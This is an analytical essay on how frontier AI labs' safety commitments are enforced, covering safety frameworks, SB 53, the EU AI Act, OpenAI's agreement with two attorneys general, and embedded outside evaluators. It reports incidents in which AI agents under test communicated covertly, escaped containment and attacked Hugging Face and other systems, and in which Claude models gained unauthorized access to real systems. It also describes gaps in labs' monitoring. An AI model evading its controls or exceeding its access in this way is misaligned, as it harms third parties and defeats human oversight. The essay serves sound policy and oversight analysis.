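Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in France in February 2025. This document would describe which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they set. The UK government added more companies to the list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) up to the week of the French summit.

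Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, kept a list. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve:

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
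| Had not published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline therefore worked for 12 of the 20 companies, including the leading American labs. The other eight faced no penalty, no government was responsible for pursuing them, and most had less to lose from bad publicity in Washington or London.

A company could also keep this promise with a weak document. Researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so most could do much better without inventing anything. The researchers also found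 many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Rewriting the promise

The company that writes a framework can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, was the first of the twelve. Anthropic's main promise was not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels until it had matching safeguards. It issued a second version in October 2024. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that the standard no longer required stopping some insiders from stealing the model weights. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level.

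The third version, from February 2026, went much further and dropped Anthropic's promise to hold back on its own if its safeguards were not ready. The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones kept going.

That argument has some merit, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need changes. Microsoft's antitrust decree also changed repeatedly, but Microsoft needed the agreement of the plaintiffs or the judge, and after each change it still had to provide the manuals. Anthropic needed only its own approval, and it could drop the duty altogether. The penalty for withdrawing, E in the condition for keeping a voluntary promise, was whatever criticism followed. The risk of withdrawal is greatest just before a promise would start to burden the company, because that is when the company has the most reason to reconsider it and the public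 has the least time to object.

Other labs have made similar changes. OpenAI removed manipulation from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The Midas Project, which tracks such revisions, objects that labs write the standards that others grade them against. It reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that labs tend to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

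On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

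Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but not when a training run begins or what its researchers used on a given day. The company's computing records should show both, so an employee could check, as could an outside evaluator with enough access. But nobody gave Anthropic anything in return for the delay, and it isn't clear that anyone has a right to enforce it. The dates are at least precise, so Anthropic could not start the run in December and argue that the wording was ambiguous.

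### What California and the EU added

Two laws now give some of these documents legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do that, which includes a safety framework and a report on each model.

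| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty also requires annual revenue over $500 million | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
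| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, as it was with the disinformation code, but a lab that refuses to sign must still show that it meets the Act's duties some other way. A lab therefore gains less by withdrawing than Twitter did in 2023, when leaving the disinformation code ended its promises on the subject.

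SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. McGuireWoods (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who disclose a danger to the public or a violation of the act, and it bans false or misleading statements. Anthropic could still drop a promise under such a law, but a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

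Much of the resulting information stays inside the government. Large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The California Legislature exempted these summaries, the incident reports and employees' disclosures from public records requests. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, but ZwillGen notes that the report will include only anonymized, aggregated information. The public will find it hard to tell whether the state acted on what it learned, as with a confidential monitorship.

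The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Suppose that adding a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost a lab $50 million. If the lab releases the model anyway and commits one violation, the most it can owe under SB 53 is

p × q × L = 1 × 1 × $1 million

even if the state is certain to notice and certain to act. The lab saves $49 million. A court might count many violations, and a public finding could damage the company in other ways, but the fine alone would deter little. In Europe, a lab with $20 billion in turnover could owe up to $600 million for the same decision, which would deter it if p × q were above one-twelfth.

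### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying safety report that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in the framework not to release a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place.

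According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the special protections against *misalignment* that its framework required. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results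 on tests of autonomous work, and that the company should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

Whichever side was right about the wording, the dispute shows a problem with binding a company to its own document. OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it, chose the tests that decided whether it applied, and published the interpretation along with the model it applied to. Facebook's managers were in a similar position, since they supplied the assertions that their privacy assessor checked. But in OpenAI's case an outside group could compare two public documents and identify a possible breach within days, which nobody could have done with Facebook's unpublished assessments.

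The group could do no more than identify it, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The escape in July and the lawsuits

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, the kind of safeguard at issue in the February complaint. Nobody has shown that those safeguards would have prevented the attack, which involved different models. But the complaint had concerned this kind of danger, and five months had passed without any public action on it.

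California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, served an investigative subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies, and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

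The complaint's opening page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the claims under the Unfair Competition Law as creating a nuisance, making deceptive statements about safety, and developing capable models without adequate safeguards. Bonta may have preferred these older laws because a court can use them to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while the remedy in SB 53 is a fine. The older laws also don't depend on what OpenAI chose to write in a framework. SB 53 may still have mattered by leading the state to watch the company's safety practices before the suit.

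The investigation also tested whether the state could get the information it needed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state calls this obstruction, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. If they are accurate, an enforcer with subpoena power was learning less from a frontier lab than Microsoft's technical committee could learn by working on site.

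Private groups found another way around the limits of SB 53. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They want a court order, not money. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they themselves lost money or property, so the nonprofits may have trouble establishing standing, as outsiders did in several of the earlier cases.

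### Does liability make companies promise less?

One objection to SB 53 is that companies will promise less in their frameworks once a breach has consequences. Platforms did this with the EU disinformation code, dropping 31 percent of their measures as the code became auditable. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, and comparing its two documents is the best available test of the objection.

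The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains in use and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The table compares the new document with the April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework.

| Clause | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
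|---|---|---|
| Harm it aims to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
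| What a capability level triggers | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | Three tiers, with no particular safeguards attached to any of them |
| When OpenAI holds a model back | Until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk for its level | If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which OpenAI judges |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for some large-scale internal use | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |

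The objection looks right about what OpenAI must do. The older framework ties certain findings to certain kinds of safeguard, which is how the Midas Project could allege a breach. In the newer one, OpenAI says only that it will fit its safeguards to what a model can do and how it is deployed, "as appropriate". A watchdog would struggle to prove from a safety report that OpenAI had violated that clause. OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and says it "may" consult outside experts.

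The clause on internal use is particularly weak in light of that July's attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment. The framework covers models deployed externally and only some internal risks. Escaping a test environment is probably one of those risks, since the document defines loss of control to include evading a developer's controls. But OpenAI could dispute whether testing an unreleased model counts as deployment.

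On other points, the legally binding document is stricter. Its threshold for severe harm is 50 deaths instead of thousands, because SB 53 set that number. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework, although OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage and relies mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI must reassess the document every year and publish a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For its most capable models in the EU, it must decide every six months whether its safety report needs an update. The two laws widened the range of risks OpenAI addresses but still let it be vague about what it will do.

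Supporters of SB 53 can also reply that companies weaken voluntary promises even when they face no liability for breaking them. Anthropic's promise to hold back was in a policy that SB 53 did not bind, and the company dropped it, citing competition. A company that writes less ambitious terms because it expects to be held to them at least shows the public which promises it takes seriously. Moving a promise into a voluntary document also doesn't put it beyond the law, since California is now suing OpenAI partly over public statements about its safeguards.

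That reply is a persuasive defense of liability, but not of a law that lets companies choose their own duties. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. A company that is liable only for what it volunteers can reduce its exposure by volunteering less. Meta's housing settlement avoided this problem because the government negotiated the targets. A legislature could avoid it for frontier labs by requiring certain safeguards at certain levels of capability, though it would have to choose those levels while the science of testing for them is still unsettled.

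In August 2026, a few weeks after the attack, OpenAI said that SB 53, which it had opposed, should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change of position to the attack. OpenAI had already proposed in June that Congress write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Supporting stricter rules is easiest while public attention is on safety, so a better test will be whether OpenAI still backs the amendments once that attention has faded and legislators are negotiating the details.

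## OpenAI's agreement with the California and Delaware attorneys general

Under SB 53, California can fine OpenAI for breaking promises that the company mostly writes itself. OpenAI had less freedom to choose its commitments in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose a change in its corporate structure. They insisted on 20 concessions, several of them about safety.

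### Why OpenAI needed two states not to object

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no owners who can sue when its managers abandon its purpose, so state law makes a public official responsible for enforcing that purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

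California had a claim because OpenAI operated and held assets there. Advocates who wanted the state to intervene set out the law in *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*: everything such a charity owns is dedicated to charitable purposes, and the attorney general must ensure that the charity uses it for them.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move its business into a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The PBC would have run everything to do with AI, while the nonprofit funded work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight too, because their powers over charities would no longer have reached the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares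 this plan with the outcome. (Not For Private Gain is a coalition of legal advocates and other critics of the restructuring.)

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. A lawsuit from either could have long delayed OpenAI's restructuring, a problem for a company that needed to raise huge sums and hoped to go public. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. When the deal closed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion.

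Not For Private Gain considered the agreement a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit had given up its claim to profits above a cap, and OpenAI had once promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. The two states regained some control over safety but did not restore the old structure.

### What the memorandum requires

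The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out the terms. Delaware's Statement of No Objection followed a day later with nearly the same conditions, though only California made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state.

The nonprofit has the "sole power" to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but so can shareholders. The PBC's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the nonprofit's 26 percent stake counts in that vote, removing a director over its objection would take about nine-tenths of the other shares (66.7 ÷ 74). That is unlikely for now, but it becomes more likely as OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

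On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Not For Private Gain coalition regards this rule as the most important concession, and it is unusually strict for a for-profit company. But it is very hard to police. Suppose that holding back a model for two months would cost OpenAI $1 billion. A director who votes to release it can say that the public benefits from having it sooner, and nobody can tell whether the money influenced the vote. The coalition suggested that the attorneys general require written reasons at the time of each major decision, but the memorandum does not require them.

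The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) but may attend that board's meetings. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. California gets a copy of that contract, but OpenAI has not published it or the 2024 board document that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

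Within a year, a second director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations for these meetings.

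**Notice of major changes.** The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material weakening of its own special shares, or a move out of California. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The memorandum gives the state only advance warning, so to stop a change, Bonta would have to use his general powers over charities.

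### Enforcement terms

Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted in advance. The agreement has no expiration date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot wait for it to expire, as Meta could with its housing settlement, or rewrite it alone, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The nonprofit's control of the PBC is not necessarily permanent, because it depends on a special class of shares, called Class N, that the nonprofit's board may decide to give up. The memorandum would then remain in force without its main safeguard. The board would presumably have to give the state 21 days' notice of a change of control, and it would have to explain how the decision served the mission.

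The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and creates no standing monitor. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the major changes that require notice. If Bonta's office wanted an engineer to check whether OpenAI was containing its models during tests, the memorandum would provide neither funding nor access. Microsoft's antitrust decree provided both for its technical committee.

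However, California gave up little. Bonta promised only not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved his rights in any other litigation. By contrast, BrooklynSpeaks gave up its lawsuit, and the Federal Trade Commission released Facebook from claims the agency might not have discovered.

In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition cited new evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If that evidence showed OpenAI had withheld something important, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer held. Undoing the restructuring would be harder, because investors have since put money into the new company.

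Bonta also has a version of the Brooklyn agencies' problem, because a severe penalty against OpenAI could harm the nonprofit whose assets he is supposed to protect. Those assets consist largely of a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, so a $10 billion fall in the company's value would cost the nonprofit $2.6 billion. That risk is a reason to prefer remedies that change OpenAI's conduct.

### The first year

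Two groups of critics have compared OpenAI's record with the agreement. Not For Private Gain (2026) did so term by term in September, and a second coalition published *OpenAI Report Card* around the agreement's first anniversary.

| Commitment | Public record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second director serving only the nonprofit, within a year | OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9 |
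| A safety committee able to halt releases | Its chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A public report at least once a year | None published as of the September review |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | No public information |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event that required it |

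Not For Private Gain finished its review before OpenAI appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI was reacting to the uproar over its safety practices. This assessment seems a little harsh, since OpenAI met the requirement about six weeks before the agreement's one-year deadline. Christiano also has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in 2025.

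The complaint about the rest of the board is stronger, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board. They include two finance executives who joined both boards in July and whose companies are OpenAI customers. The nine hold a majority when the nonprofit's board votes on PBC proposals that need its approval under the memorandum, and when it decides how much help it reasonably needs from the PBC. The agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, and the PBC's compliance chief helps provide it.

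The best evidence that the structure has some effect is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, favor money when it conflicts with their mission. The delays Kolter described are at least a partial exception. But he did not date the two formal requests, and the committee had the same powers before the memorandum, so they may not have resulted from it. The public learned of them only because Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, sued OpenAI.

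OpenAI's record on staffing is weaker. Part-time directors with no staff would have trouble checking what a company of thousands tells them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and by September it still had no chief executive. The hires that Not For Private Gain could identify worked on grants and general operations. Asked about safety researchers at the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to do research, so his answer does not show a breach. But it suggests that he sees the nonprofit mainly as a funder, although the agreement makes it the overseer of the PBC's safety decisions.

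The annual report is the simplest promise to check, but its wording leaves room for argument. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date for the first. The natural reading is that it is due around October 28, 2026, a year after the restructuring. The memorandum also doesn't specify any contents beyond progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain when the safety committee has used its powers and how much staff time it gets, in numbers that readers can compare from year to year, but OpenAI could publish a report on time without any of this.

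The two coalitions disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain finds the mission unchanged. They may be referring to different texts. The memorandum protects only the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI can describe its mission differently elsewhere without breaking this term.

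### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 the agreement faced a much harder test. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of unreleased models in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

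OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May, when some noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, employees connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

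The mission-only rule is meant to govern decisions like resuming a test, because stopping causes delays and costs money. Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule. But the rule binds directors, and the public record so far describes decisions by employees. If nobody brought the problem to the board or the safety committee, the directors may never have had a decision to make under the rule. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the committee could have ordered a stop. The public record does not show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

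The power to halt a release also matters less when a model can do damage before it is released. The attorneys general negotiated in 2025 with products in mind, as was natural then, and gave the committee explicit power over releases. A clause requiring OpenAI to report every loss of control to the committee within a day or two would have been more useful here.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued both the PBC and the OpenAI Foundation under the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. The nonprofit that signed the memorandum is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

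Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the California Department of Justice describes intrusions into informational websites and into foreign government databases holding health information. OpenAI disclosed several other incidents in September. It is hard to judge how serious most of the more than 80 alleged losses of control were because, according to the state, OpenAI refused to give details of all of them.

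Bonta wants a court order against the unlawful practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as reported by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If the court counted one violation per incident for each defendant, the penalties would come to

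80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court might count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements, and reach a far larger sum. Even so, an order about how OpenAI tests its models is probably the larger threat. OpenAI would risk contempt if it disobeyed, as Microsoft would have under its decree.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. That claim has some support, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organizations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed out that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a process for disclosing misaligned behavior. His response answers part of the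 charge of secrecy, but it does not explain why, if the state's account is correct, OpenAI responded to subpoenas largely with material it had already published.

### Why the memorandum was not the basis of the suit

Bonta built the case on laws that apply to any business in California, even though he was suing a signatory of the memorandum over an alleged failure of safety oversight, in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes. The complaint's first page lists two grounds, neither of which is breach of the memorandum, and the opening summary of the state's case does not mention the agreement.

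The likely reason is that the memorandum mostly settles who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, with little on how safe OpenAI's tests have to be. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, the state would need evidence of what directors knew and why they acted, but to prove deception, it can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties, while the memorandum sets no fixed payment for a breach.

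The agreement did little to help the state gather evidence either. Senior PBC staff had promised to be available every quarter, but the memorandum contains no general right to inspect records or question employees. Bonta used subpoenas, which he could have served without the agreement. The meetings may have given his lawyers useful background, but nobody outside the two organizations can know.

On the deterrence condition, the memorandum did little to raise the chance of detection, and the loss it threatened was uncertain. It helped by keeping an official interested. Bonta had investigated the restructuring for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and had publicly assured people that the deal would make safety a priority. An attorney general who has vouched for a company's safety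 has a reason to act when that safety fails, but also a reason not to dwell on the agreement that was supposed to prevent the failure. There is no evidence that such reluctance influenced the complaint.

### Consumer-protection law and safety claims

Consumer law applies regardless of what OpenAI writes in its framework, and it covers promises in blog posts and interviews that no regulator negotiated. But a deception claim depends on the company having said something. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A lab that ran equally dangerous tests but never described its precautions would be harder to accuse of deception. If courts punish only false assurances, lawyers may advise labs to give fewer assurances, leaving the public with less information. The nuisance claim partly avoids this problem because it concerns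 the danger itself. It also fits the facts better, since the July attack hit another company's computer system and did not depend on deceiving customers.

Other states have used consumer law for more familiar kinds of harm. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight of them, including Arizona, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. They allege that its chatbot hurt children and gave adults dangerous medical advice. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In these cases the people allegedly harmed were using the product, so the states do not have to extend consumer law as far as California does. On the day the eight states sued, the Federal Trade Commission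 demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards.

### The coming sale of shares

The memorandum may matter more when OpenAI sells shares to the public. The company has submitted a draft filing to federal regulators, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Under the memorandum, the PBC generally needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, and the attorney general must be notified of any change that would materially weaken the nonprofit's special shares. These duties are precise and concern recorded events, and the state can charge the nonprofit for experts to review the changes reported to it.

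A public offering does not by itself require notice. If OpenAI structures the offering so that the nonprofit's formal rights stay the same, Bonta's office gets no special warning and no paid experts, even though new shareholders would dilute the nonprofit's stake and press the company for returns. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that the nonprofit's control and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

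## Outside checks inside frontier labs

California had to subpoena OpenAI for information about its safety tests and says it received little. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. How much an evaluator can find out depends partly on which promise is being checked, because the evidence may be on a public website or on the lab's own servers.

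### The evidence behind each kind of promise

Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish something. A reader can check Mistral AI's Seoul promise to publish a safety framework in a few minutes, using only the list of signatories, the deadline and Mistral's website. METR had found no framework there by December 2025.

A promise to test a model before releasing it is harder to check, because the evidence is in the lab's internal records. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. To confirm this, a checker would need dated test logs, the release date, and something that links the tested version to the released one, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's files. That link matters because labs often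 share unfinished models, which can change before release. OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as work on "early model checkpoints". Testers can confirm what they received, but that alone doesn't show what OpenAI released.

Records can also be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, an omission the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Preparing for an outside reader had therefore exposed the gap before METR examined the missing transcripts. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged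 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the company found nothing else as serious, although this search still relied on a Claude model to judge the behavior of Claude models.

Whether a lab's model weights are secure is a different kind of question. The lab can describe its defenses and keep records of installing them, but neither shows that a thief would fail. Somebody has to try. Testers could plant a dummy file as large as the real weights and attempt to copy it out unnoticed. Suppose the file is 2,000 gigabytes and the network blocks any transfer faster than 5 gigabytes an hour. The theft would take

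2,000 ÷ 5 = 400 hours

or nearly 17 days, during which security staff might notice it. If 20 independent attempts all failed, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence only that such attempts succeed less than about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Even that figure would apply only to attackers as skilled as the testers, and a foreign intelligence service may be better.

Evaluators have already tested some labs' internal monitoring directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, testers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

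### The arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify the lab's safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with a team from METR.

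In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for studying how models work.

The third arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence.") On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

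| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | METR takes no fee; the others' terms are not public | Not public |
| Who can dismiss the checker | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| What the checker may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Whatever its agreed scope covers | Not public |
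| Whether the lab can redact or delay a report | It can require redactions but cannot veto a report | It can redact confidential information and request delays | Not public |
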